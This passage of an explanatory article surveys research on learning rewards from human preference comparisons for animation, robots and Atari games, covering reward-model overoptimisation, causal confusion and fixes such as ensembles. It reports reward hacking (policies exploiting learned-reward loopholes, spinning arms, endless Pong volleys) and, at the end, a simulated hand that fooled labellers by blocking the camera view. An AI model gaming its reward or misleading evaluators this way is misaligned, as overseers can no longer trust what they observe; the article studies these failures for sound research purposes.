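| 600 | 2.78 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

For the first 600 steps, the animations improved according to the learned score and still showed the right action. After that, more of them showed the wrong action. Their distance from the recordings also jumped, although this is harder to interpret because some recordings were faulty.

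The student volunteers could not have noticed the wrong actions, because the researchers hid the descriptions from them. If the generator produced a smooth walk when the instruction was to throw, the volunteers saw only a smooth walk. The original labellers had not seen the descriptions either, so the reward model, MotionCritic, could not have learned from their choices that the action mattered. The volunteers' independent judgments agreed with MotionCritic's scores on how natural the animations looked, but neither measured whether the action was correct.

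The researchers highlight the 600-step version, where the other measures had held up. They also warn against using MotionCritic both to train a generator and to evaluate it. The table supports this warning, because the MotionCritic score peaked at 700 steps, when the match to the requested action had already begun to fall.

### A score for humanoid robots that nobody has trained on

In August 2026, *HumanTracker* introduced a similar model for humanoid robots, called HumanScore, which scores how well a simulated robot reproduces a recorded human movement. Engineers usually measure this by the average error in the robot's joint angles, which can be low even when the feet slide or touch down at the wrong moment. For example, on the benchmark's movements that involve objects, a control program called TWIST2 had a smaller average joint error than one called SONIC (0.111 radians against 0.128),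 but its HumanScore was lower (28 out of 100 against 55).

Six doctoral researchers who specialise in humanoid robots labelled 6,000 pairs of simulated attempts, most of them five seconds long. Their instructions gave first priority to whether either robot failed or lost its balance, followed by jitter, sliding feet, consistent walking and the naturalness of the whole body. Mirroring every pair then doubled the data to 12,000 pairs without any new judgments.

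HumanScore receives 539 numbers for each frame, including the forces on the robot's feet and the posture it is supposed to copy. On comparisons from movements that the researchers had kept out of the training data, it picked the same attempt as the labellers 90.8% of the time. The researchers ran the same comparisons through the usual engineering measures:

| Measure | Same choice as the labellers |
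|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% |
| Error in the position of body parts | 84.1% |
| Error in joint speed | 84.0% |
| Error in joint angle | 80.5% |
| Correct foot contact | 78.8% |
| Jerk | 72.3% |
| Acceleration | 69.3% |

HumanScore's advantage over the best simple measure is about seven points, much smaller than MotionCritic's. That makes sense because the robot has a recording to copy, and an attempt that strays far from it usually looks worse. The 95% range for HumanScore is 87.4% to 93.8%, which just overlaps with the range for position error. The comparison also covers only pairs in which the labellers had a clear preference, not those they called similar.

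HumanScore's predictions improved steadily as its input grew from one second of each attempt to five. Sliding, drifting and recovering from a stumble take time to become visible. This result supports the concern that clips of one or two seconds leave out part of what people care about, though it doesn't show that a policy could learn as easily from longer clips.

The same six specialists labeled the training and test pairs, working from a fixed list of priorities, with one judgment per pair. The 90.8% therefore measures how well the model predicts these specialists' choices. The test doesn't show how often two of them would have agreed, or whether an ordinary viewer would rank the attempts in the same order. It also used the same four control programs and the same robot as the training data. Several people worked on both *HumanTracker* and Humanoid-GPT, the program with the highest scores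 on most movements, which is another reason to want outside judges.

The researchers used HumanScore only for evaluation and say that a policy trained on it could exploit the model's imperfections. They would want explicit limits on the training and an independent human evaluation first. High agreement on existing behaviour is a good reason to try the score as a reward, but MotionCritic's last 200 steps show why agreement alone isn't enough.

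### Expressive gaits from four rankings

A walk can also fit a particular mood well or badly. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025), people asked a small four-legged robot to move in a way that looked happy, scared or playful, then refined the result by ranking examples.

They made the problem much smaller before asking anyone for an opinion. They trained one policy in advance to follow any combination of five settings: speed, the tilt of the body, and three numbers that select a trot, a pace or a bound. What remained was to find the five numbers that a user wanted. The method does this in three steps:

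- The user describes the mood, and the language model GPT-4 proposes several combinations of settings that might suit it.
- The robot performs each one, and the user ranks them.
- A program fits the five settings to the ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the policy uses the result straight away, without retraining.

Ranking four examples gives six comparisons. The program gets more by assuming that a user who prefers one performance to another also prefers every short piece of it. This is a strong assumption, since the user may have liked the start of a walk and disliked the end.

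For the first study, an expert chose the target settings for five moods (happy, sad, scared, angry and excited), and a program ranked the examples by how well they matched the target. Eleven people who had supplied none of the labels then watched videos of the results and compared the new method with three alternatives. They preferred the new method 76% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how well the robot expressed the mood, they gave it 5.5, against 4.4 for ranking random examples and 4.3 for using the language model's first answer. Their ratings show that outsiders could recognise the moods in the gaits, but the labels reflected the expert's taste, expressed as five numbers.

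In the second study, Clark and colleagues used real preferences throughout. Five people each described two moods of their own, ranked four examples for each method that needed a ranking, and then judged the final gaits. The session took about 20 minutes. They preferred the new method 77% of the time, or in 23 of 30 comparisons (five people, two moods and three alternatives). Its average rating was 5.5, compared with 4.0 for ranking random examples. Correcting the language model in words, without any ranking, was rated only 4.2, so describing what was wrong with a gait helped less than choosing between gaits.

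In this study, the judges had also supplied the labels. For a robot meant to suit one user, that user is the right person to ask, and the result is direct evidence that a handful of choices can satisfy one person's taste. But the sample was very small, and the participants may have favoured a gait that resembled one they had already ranked first.

It is less clear how much the learned reward contributed. Ranking worked well with the language model's examples but poorly with random ones, so most of the improvement may have come from having better examples to choose from. Clark and colleagues did not compare their method with the simplest alternative, letting the user pick the best of the four examples without learning a reward. The robot's five settings also limit what it can express. None of them controls hesitating before a step or speeding up with excitement, so no ranking could have taught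 the robot to do either.

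## What happens when training leaves the labelled clips behind

The four-legged robot that learned happy and scared walks had only five settings, so errors in the reward could not produce very strange walks. A policy that controls every joint can produce postures and rhythms that no labeller has compared, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses.

The reward model is fairly accurate near the clips it was fitted to, because a wrong prediction about those clips raises the loss and the program corrects it. Nothing corrects a wrong prediction about a movement that appears in no clip. If the predicted reward is too low, the policy may miss a movement that people would have liked. If it is too high, training steers the policy towards a movement that people like less than the model predicts.

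### How picking the highest score picks errors

To see the size of the effect, suppose a program generates 1,000 candidate movements and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the candidate's true quality and the reward model's error, which are independent random draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.414, the square root of 2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve is 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.414, or 4.58. True quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score, or 2.29.

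Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error both average zero and follow bell curves, it is:

`expected quality = score * var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))`

Here `var` is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's variance were a quarter of the quality's, 80% of the winning score would be real quality.

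The score overstates the winner's quality, but choosing by score still helped, since a candidate picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. Under this rule a higher score always means a higher expected quality, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, the rule can't explain why quality sometimes falls as the score keeps rising.

### What makes quality fall

A fall requires errors that grow away from the data, or very large errors that turn up more often than a bell curve allows. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a glitch, perhaps a body shaking so fast that the reward model has seen nothing like it. Its true quality is -3, but its score is 8. The table gives the expected score and quality of the winner with and without such glitches:

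| Candidates | Score, no glitches | Quality, no glitches | Score, with glitches | Quality, with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.23 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.97 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.74 | -1.05 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.00 | -3.00 |

A glitch is rare among ten candidates but almost certain to appear among ten thousand, where it gets the highest score. The score rises steadily down the table, so someone who watched only the score would think the clips were improving.

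Quality drops below zero here because the large errors occur on bad movements. If very large errors were common but unrelated to quality, the program would choose the winner almost entirely because of its error, and the winner's quality would fall back towards the average, but not below it.

Errors can also grow gradually. Gao and colleagues give the example of a language model whose longer answers are always better in the labelled data. The reward model infers that longer is always better, which is wrong beyond some length. They had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Similarly, labellers might prefer the faster backflip in every pair they see, and a reward model that continued the trend would favour a spin too fast to land. This differs from relying on a feature that is misleading even within the data, because speed did match the labellers'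 preferences in the clips they saw.

Reinforcement learning, like picking the best of many outputs, favours movements that the learned reward overrates. Each update makes high-scoring actions more likely, and the next update starts from the changed policy. Repeated updates can therefore lead the policy to movements it would practically never have produced at the start, whereas picking the best of many outputs can only return something the original policy might have done anyway.

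### Atari games without new labels

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people compare clips only at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" explains that a reward model fitted only to early clips captures just part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won. The model could learn from them that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. The labels were synthetic, so human mistakes can't be why the model missed part of the reward.

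The endless volley is competent play with no visible fault. A policy trained for style could go wrong in the same way if its early clips mostly showed stumbles. It might learn to avoid every fault the labellers had rejected, but never learn the flourish they would have preferred.

Ibarz and colleagues ran a different test, with reward models that had already seen skilled play. They took the model from the most successful run in each of nine games, froze it, and used it to train a new policy for 50 million steps. A finished reward model ought to make learning easier. But in no game did the frozen model do significantly better than continued labelling, and in three games it did much worse. The table sets those results beside the failures they found when a person kept labelling:

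| Game | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye | Synthetic, then frozen | The policy exploited loopholes, so the learned reward rose dramatically while the game score fell |
| Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest | Synthetic, then frozen | No comparable collapse |
| Pong, Breakout | Human, throughout training | The policy sometimes dropped the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit |
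| Montezuma's Revenge | Human, throughout training | The labeller penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive |

Ibarz and colleagues trace some of the loopholes to the model giving rewards at slightly the wrong moments. Suppose a model gives a reward when the player approaches a treasure instead of when the player takes it. The total reward over a normal game is still about right, but a policy can step towards the treasure and back indefinitely, collecting the reward each time. Games in which points are rare are also harder to learn from, because most pairs of clips contain no points and produce ties.

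They report persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. This finding excludes the dropped balls in Pong and Breakout, which they count separately as a difference between what the labeller wanted and what the game scores. The labeller had prioritised hitting the ball, so more labels of the same kind would have kept favouring hits and would not have helped. A 1.7-second clip may also show the easy hit without the dropped ball that led to it.

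### Training a new policy on an old reward

A reward model that trains one policy well can fail to train another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) compared an original policy, trained while labels were still arriving, with new policies that started from random behaviour and trained on the frozen reward model.

The main experiment used HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner from the 2017 work, with a true reward of forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Every run used 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, divided into 50 rounds. The runs differed in how long the original policy trained between rounds, from 20,000 steps (1 million in total) to 160,000 steps (8 million in total). At each setting, the researchers fitted ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

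With longer training between rounds, the original policy earned more true reward and the new policies earned less. McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the clips. With 8 million steps between rounds, the original policy soon ran well, so most of the 2,000 comparisons were between clips of good running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good.

They hypothesize that a reward model fitted mostly to good running has too few examples of the stages between flailing and running. A new policy starts by flailing, where the model's rewards are unreliable. The original policy also started that way, but it was trained with an earlier version of the reward model, fitted to the clumsy clips of that time. A new policy's movements can therefore be as far from the labelled clips as those of a policy that has found some bizarre new movement.

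The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by adding clumsy clips to the 8-million-step data. HalfCheetah's true reward is also very simple, and the effect did not appear in a small grid world. There, longer training left the new policies about as good as before, even though the measured distance between the learned reward and the true one grew.

Keeping old labels is probably not enough. Ibarz and colleagues' program stored every comparison, including those from the start of training, but its frozen models still failed in three games.

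The result matters most to anyone who wants to reuse a reward. A studio might learn a reward for graceful walking with one policy and then use it to train a larger network. The first policy's graceful walking is little evidence that this will work. McKinney and colleagues recommend routinely testing learned rewards by training new policies with them. They note that anyone who needs only the original policy can keep it and discard the reward.

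### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how far training can go before quality falls. In experiments with language models, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they treated its score as the true quality. They fitted smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those labels, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

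They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the trained policy and the policy it started as. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of:

`ln(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)`

The KL divergence is zero if training has changed nothing. An output that training has made ten times as likely contributes 2.3. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9.

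With `d` as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- For choosing the best of several answers, `R(d) = d * (a - b*d)`.
- For reinforcement learning, `R(d) = d * (a - b*ln(d))`.

`R` is the gain in gold score since the start. The constants `a` and `b` depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. In both formulas, the `a` term produces the early rise in `R` and the `b` term produces the later fall.

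The reinforcement learning curve peaks at `d = exp(a/b - 1)`. If `a` is 1 and `b` is 0.4, the peak is at `d` = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79. If training continues to a KL divergence of about 148, the gain falls to zero. The position of the peak is very sensitive to `b`, which reflects how quickly the errors grow. Reducing `b` to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 106 and raises the gain there to 3.09.

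Gao and colleagues expect ordinary selection error to reduce `a`, and failures outside the training data to be mostly responsible for `b`. With reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller `b`, while `a` hardly changed. This fits the idea that larger models make fewer serious errors on unfamiliar answers.

The best evidence for the curves is that the researchers chose the best-of-several formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. They also added a penalty on KL divergence to the reward, a common safeguard. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

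The peak marks the point where a small model's errors begin to outweigh its guidance, as measured by the bigger gold model. People might have objected earlier or later, and Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. The numbers also don't transfer to robots, because the reward models in that study were barely better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while 700 were enough for most of the simulated robots in 2017.

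### What later work has changed

Drift can also occur without a separate reward model. Some newer methods adjust a language model directly from the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. The formula's prediction errors were about half those of a quadratic curve. The true score again came from a model, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer. A correction that discouraged long answers did not remove the decline in this score.

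Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as a choice among many possible answers whose true qualities are independent draws from a bell curve, with comparisons as the only information about which draws are high. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed:

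`s * sqrt(2 * min(K, ln(1 + 2*p*M)))`

Here `s` is the standard deviation of the true quality, `K` is the KL divergence allowed in training, `M` is the number of comparisons, and `p` is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller term in the `min` sets the limit on the gain. While `K` is the smaller, more training can still help. Once `K` passes the logarithm, the limit stops rising, and further training only adds to the risk of exploiting errors.

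Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons helps only a little. When `p` is 1, a KL divergence of about 7.6 is supported by 1,000 comparisons, and about 9.9 by 10,000. That tenfold increase in comparisons raises the limit on the gain by only 14%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A 70-billion-parameter model provided both the labels and the true score, so this work also doesn't show whether people would agree. The proof also assumes that knowing one answer's quality doesn't help predict another's. Similar movements usually have similar quality, so a comparison between two backflips should help predict the quality of many others. For robots, the formula's general lesson that more labels justify only slightly more training is a safer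 guide than its numbers.

A project about style has no gold score to plot, and the learned reward doesn't show when quality has started to fall. To find that point, people have to compare behaviour from several stages of training, as they did for MotionCritic.

### What continued labelling can fix

When labelling continues, the labeller can see an exploit. If the policy starts to shake for reward, some of the next clips will show it shaking, the labeller will reject them, and the program will lower the reward for shaking. Ibarz and colleagues credit this process with preventing persistent reward hacking in their main experiments.

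Labelling new clips during training corrects an exploit only once the exploit is common enough to appear in the clips. The full schedule spread 6,300 labels over 50 million steps. Each label compares two clips, so about 25 clips came from every 100,000 steps on average. Those clips have a 22% chance of including an exploit if the policy spends 1% of its time on it, and a 93% chance if it spends 10%.

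The policy keeps training on an error in the learned reward until new labels correct it. When people supplied the labels, new ones arrived only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. Even while labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw periods when the learned reward rose and the game score fell before recovering, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose training covers a total distance `d` in `k` equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. The final gain then increases by:

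`b * d * ln(k)`

In the earlier example, with `b` at 0.4 and `d` at 4.48, using four stages instead of one would raise the gain from 1.79 to 4.28. This result was derived but not tested. It assumes that `a` and `b` stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it must stop holding when the stages become very short. The increase depends only on `b`, so fresh labels reduce the harm from unfamiliar behaviour but not the ordinary selection error in the 1,000-candidate example.

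In the HalfCheetah result, labelling throughout training kept the original policy on course, but the resulting reward was also not always fit to train another policy. To do both, a labelling schedule would have to keep including clumsy and middling behaviour after the policy has improved beyond it.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble can help without any new labels. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid world with a wall across the middle and a two-cell gap in it. The true reward was for staying in the inside room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little about the outside room.

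With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original policies, so its benefit was visible only in the new ones.

The single networks had given some cells outside the labelled region a higher reward than any cell inside it. Averaging several networks shrinks these peaks when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose each network's error in each of 200 unlabelled cells is an independent draw with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The largest overestimate is about 2.7 for one network and about 1.2 for the average of five. If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average's largest overestimate is still about 2.1.

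Networks of the same design, fitted to overlapping labels, will share some mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. For example, if no labelled Pong clip shows a won point, every network lacks the same information. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the default reward was an average of three networks, but the Pong policy still learned to volley forever when all the labels came from the start of training.

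### Penalising or rewarding disagreement

The reward can also include the networks' disagreement. A penalty subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation from the average reward, and a bonus adds one. Merk and colleagues use a bonus for their acrobatic drone. At each step, the program draws a random number from a bell curve with the same standard deviation as the networks' rewards, removes any minus sign and adds the result to the reward. On average, this adds 0.8 standard deviations.

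The table applies that bonus, and a penalty of one standard deviation, to three invented movements:

| Movement | Average reward | Disagreement | With penalty | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar flip | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| Untried twist | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.38 |
| Violent shaking | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.84 |

The plain average ranks the shaking highest. The penalty ranks the familiar flip highest and keeps the policy close to movements that labellers have seen, so the policy would never discover the twist, even if people would have found it beautiful. The bonus raises the shaking's score further. This is useful if a labeller is about to see the shaking, because one round of comparisons can expose the error, and the policy can then move on to the twist.

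A bonus therefore makes sense in a simulator while people are still labelling, because a strange movement takes up only a few seconds of their time. A penalty makes sense once labelling ends, when someone reuses a frozen reward, or when the policy will control a real machine. A project could use the bonus first and switch to the penalty for the last part of training.

The evidence for the bonus is mixed. On a simulated walking task with 1,000 synthetic labels, adding it raised Merk and colleagues' average score from 778 to 829, but the three runs varied by more than that. On the drone, it lowered the score until the program also restarted the worst network.

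The timing of the bonus may matter too. For the drone, Merk and colleagues list ten rounds of labelling, 400,000 steps apart, in a run of 30 million steps, so labelling would have ended after about 4 million steps. If the bonus stayed on, the policy spent most of its training earning extra reward for uncertain behaviour that no labeller would judge.

Support for the penalty on disagreement comes mainly from theory and work on language models. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which cautious rewards or ensembles reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. None of the robot and game experiments described here tested such a penalty.

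Defences that hold a policy near a trusted one also restrict legitimate improvement, as Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) note in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their experiments concern rewards corrupted by faults such as a broken sensor, not rewards learned from comparisons. In their simulated robot tasks, policies that stopped learning after an initial safe stage did much worse than ones that continued learning with a filter on suspicious experience. The restriction could be a serious drawback for style, because the movements furthest from the labelled clips include anything truly new as well as the worst exploits.

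## When the reward model learns the wrong feature or the labeller is misled

The glitches and endless volleys came from behaviour that labellers hadn't compared, and new labels could correct many of them. Two other faults can persist however many comparisons of the same kind labellers make. The reward model may fit correct labels using a feature that merely accompanied what the labellers liked. Or the labellers may choose a clip because they believe something false about it, and the reward model then accurately learns to predict those mistaken choices.

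### When graceful clips are also slow

Suppose a robot walks gracefully only when it walks slowly. Every labelled pair shows a graceful walk at 0.5 metres per second and a clumsy one at 1.5, and the labellers always choose the graceful one. A reward model could then predict every choice by scoring either grace or slowness.

To put numbers on this, give a graceful movement 1 for grace and any other movement 0, and let slowness be 1.5 minus the speed. The labellers have compared only the first two rows:

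| Movement | Speed | Reward for grace | Reward for slowness | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, graceful walk | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast, clumsy walk | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Fast, graceful walk | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slow, clumsy walk | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A policy trained on slowness alone stands still. One trained on the half-and-half reward keeps walking gracefully but slows to a creep, because slowing down raises its score. A graceful walk at 0.1 metres per second would score 1.2.

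The loss does not distinguish grace from slowness here. If the reward is `a * grace + b * slowness`, the gap in every labelled pair is `a + b`, so the labels determine only the sum. For a given sum, an L2 penalty on `a` and `b` is smallest when they are equal, so it gives both features the same weight. A real network may give slowness more weight than grace, because speed is easy to compute from the inputs while grace depends on many joints at once.

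Comparing a fast, graceful walk with a slow, clumsy one separates the two features. The grace model gives the fast walk a 73% chance of being chosen, and the slowness model gives it 27%. Each time a labeller chooses the fast walk, the odds in favour of the grace model rise by a factor of 2.7, so five such choices raise them by a factor of 148. More comparisons of the original kind would leave the odds unchanged.

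The program can show this pair only if it has a clip of a fast, graceful walk, which this robot can't yet produce. A slow, clumsy walk is easier to get. Comparing it with the slow, graceful one also helps, though less, because a model that rewards slowness predicts an even split instead of the wrong winner. If labelling continued, the labellers would see the robot standing still, but the model might learn only that complete stillness is bad, and the policy could then switch to creeping.

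### Large cubes that were always red

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, created the same problem with two simulated cubes. A robot arm had to pick up the larger cube, which was always red during training. A reward model fitted to 1,000 synthetic comparisons was right on 98% of new pairs with the same colours, but on only 54% when the larger cube was blue. When the input was camera images instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions, the same colour change reduced accuracy from 83% to 17%, so the model usually favoured the small red cube.

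More comparisons helped only a little. For a model trained on both picking and placing, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on colour-swapped picking from 57% to 69%.

To fix this, they attached a reason to each label, in this case "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that the reward network uses to describe clips. The program splits each clip's description into a part along that direction and a remainder. It then trains the network so that the first part predicts the choice and the remainder contributes about the same reward to both clips. With 2,000 comparisons per task, this raised accuracy on colour-swapped picking to 91%. With 1,000 comparisons and reasons for only a quarter of them, accuracy was still 78%.

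These reasons came from a program and were always true, whereas a person who prefers one walk to another may not know why. The placing task also helped, because its larger cube was blue, so size was the only feature that fitted the shared reason in both tasks. If every graceful clip is slow, "graceful" could just as well mean "slow". A project on style would probably need another movement, such as a leap, in which the graceful version is faster.

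Reward models for language have the same weakness. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists stylistic bias and length among the features that can raise the learned reward without improving the answer.

### Accurate predictions and useless policies

In the cube experiment, the researchers knew which feature to swap. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied cases in which the confusion arose without anyone planting it. They used three main tasks:

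- Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target.
- Feeding, in which a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth.
- Itch Scratching, in which a robot arm scratches a spot on a person's arm.

They recorded an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A program then used each task's true reward to label every possible pair among 40, 120 or 324 recordings, which gives 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The table shows the smallest and largest sets:

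| Task | Comparisons | Held-out pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

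The extra comparisons helped a good deal in Feeding and hardly at all in the other two tasks. The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training can't explain the failures. In Reacher, with the largest set of comparisons, it scored the failing policy at 45.0 and the policy trained on the true reward at 3.4.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast turning was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave it a small bonus. The policy then spun the arm much faster than in the recordings and collected a very large bonus. The reward model had correctly ranked a recording of a folded arm below one of a successful reach.

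In Feeding, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model used a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, but learned to reward front-to-back movement instead of a shorter distance to the mouth. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

Held-out comparisons drawn from the same kind of recordings as the training data can't expose such errors. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, where 0 means the two are equivalent. A larger network reduced the distance on the recorded behaviour from 0.233 to 0.210, but increased it on the trained policy's behaviour from 0.598 to 0.707.

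### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the torques. The reward model also received joint angles, turning speeds and the target's coordinates. The policy did worse the more of these irrelevant inputs the researchers left in, and it improved drastically when they removed them all. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant input.

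Doing the same for style would be hard. Turning speed does not affect whether an arm reaches its target, but it is part of what makes a movement graceful. An engineer who knew exactly which inputs mattered to grace would already have done much of the work of writing the reward by hand.

To test the effect of noisy labels, Tien and colleagues simulated four imperfect labellers. One chose randomly with probabilities given by the logistic formula, one gave slightly less weight to earlier steps, one skipped any pair in which both clips were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high while the policies got much worse. In one test with the logistic labeller, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

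The labeller who skipped bad pairs gave no wrong answers. Real labellers may do something similar by pressing "can't tell" when both robots are sprawled on the floor. The reward model then learns little about which failures are worse, even though a new policy starts out producing such failures.

To test the effect of missing information, the researchers hid the food from the reward model for the Feeding task, while the labels still depended on whether the food reached the mouth. The policy learned to bring the spoon close while spilling the food, and it succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had the full information. A policy that couldn't observe the food either, but trained on the true reward, succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so the task was still learnable and the failure came from the information missing from the reward model.

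This could easily happen with style. If labellers judge a dance with the music playing but the reward model receives only joint positions, the model cannot learn that they liked the steps that landed on the beat. It will instead reward another feature that the preferred clips share.

The researchers tried two fixes, and both failed. Penalising behaviour unlike the recordings made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. They also ran 50 rounds of new comparisons, adding ten attempts by the current policy in each round, but performance stayed poor. Continued labelling gave more encouraging results on Atari. However, the researchers call their result preliminary, and the new rounds began after the reward and policy had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that labelling from the start would fail.

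HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, was an exception, because with the two larger sets of comparisons the learned reward no longer scored the worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Searching for the clips that reveal the confusion

If the recordings include a few revealing clips, a program can look for them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studied this with fixed recordings, to which the policy adds nothing. In three of its six tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water is correlated with success, but a policy can also make the water still by stopping anywhere else.

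The IMPEC method builds one ranking of up to 30 recordings. The program picks the recording whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network, and the labeller compares it with a few others to find that place. If each answer halves the remaining range, the labeller can place a recording among 30 with about five answers. Its position then shows how it compares with the other 29.

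With 300 answers for each method, IMPEC raised the average score from 12.9 to 18.1 on an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 on one with lava. It made little difference on two of the other tasks. In a separate test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 with the ordinary method, a gap that chance could produce about 8% of the time. The ordinary method needed 1,500 comparisons for its runs to become as consistent as IMPEC's, five times IMPEC's total number of answers and ten times the number of pairs it started with.

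Additional ordinary comparisons did help here, because some of the recordings could show that still water differed from reaching the goal. But no selection method can find a fast, graceful walk in a collection that has none. IMPEC also depends on consistent answers. One mistake can put a recording in the wrong place in the ranking and create many false comparisons, and a labeller with circular preferences has no single ranking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise could be a problem and kept it low in their experiments.

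### The hand that seemed to grasp

A reward model can also learn exactly what the labellers rewarded and still train the wrong behaviour. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand meant to grasp objects had learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the labellers as if it was holding the object.

The policy misled the labellers without planning to. During trial and error, the hand sometimes passed between the camera and the object, and labellers watching a flat image took this for a grasp. The reward model learned to reward that position, so the policy produced it more often. Further comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the error, and a test with new viewers would have missed it because they would have seen the same view.

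The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth, and report that this dealt with the problem. They give no figures and don't show whether other tricks could still have fooled labellers once the lines were added.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* puts this failure into a formula. The labeller sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares clips by the total reward expected under that belief:

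`apparent reward = sum of (believed probability of each possibility * its true reward)`

If people choose between clips by how good each one looks, and the program assumes they saw everything that happened, it learns a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks, even with unlimited comparisons. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same picture.

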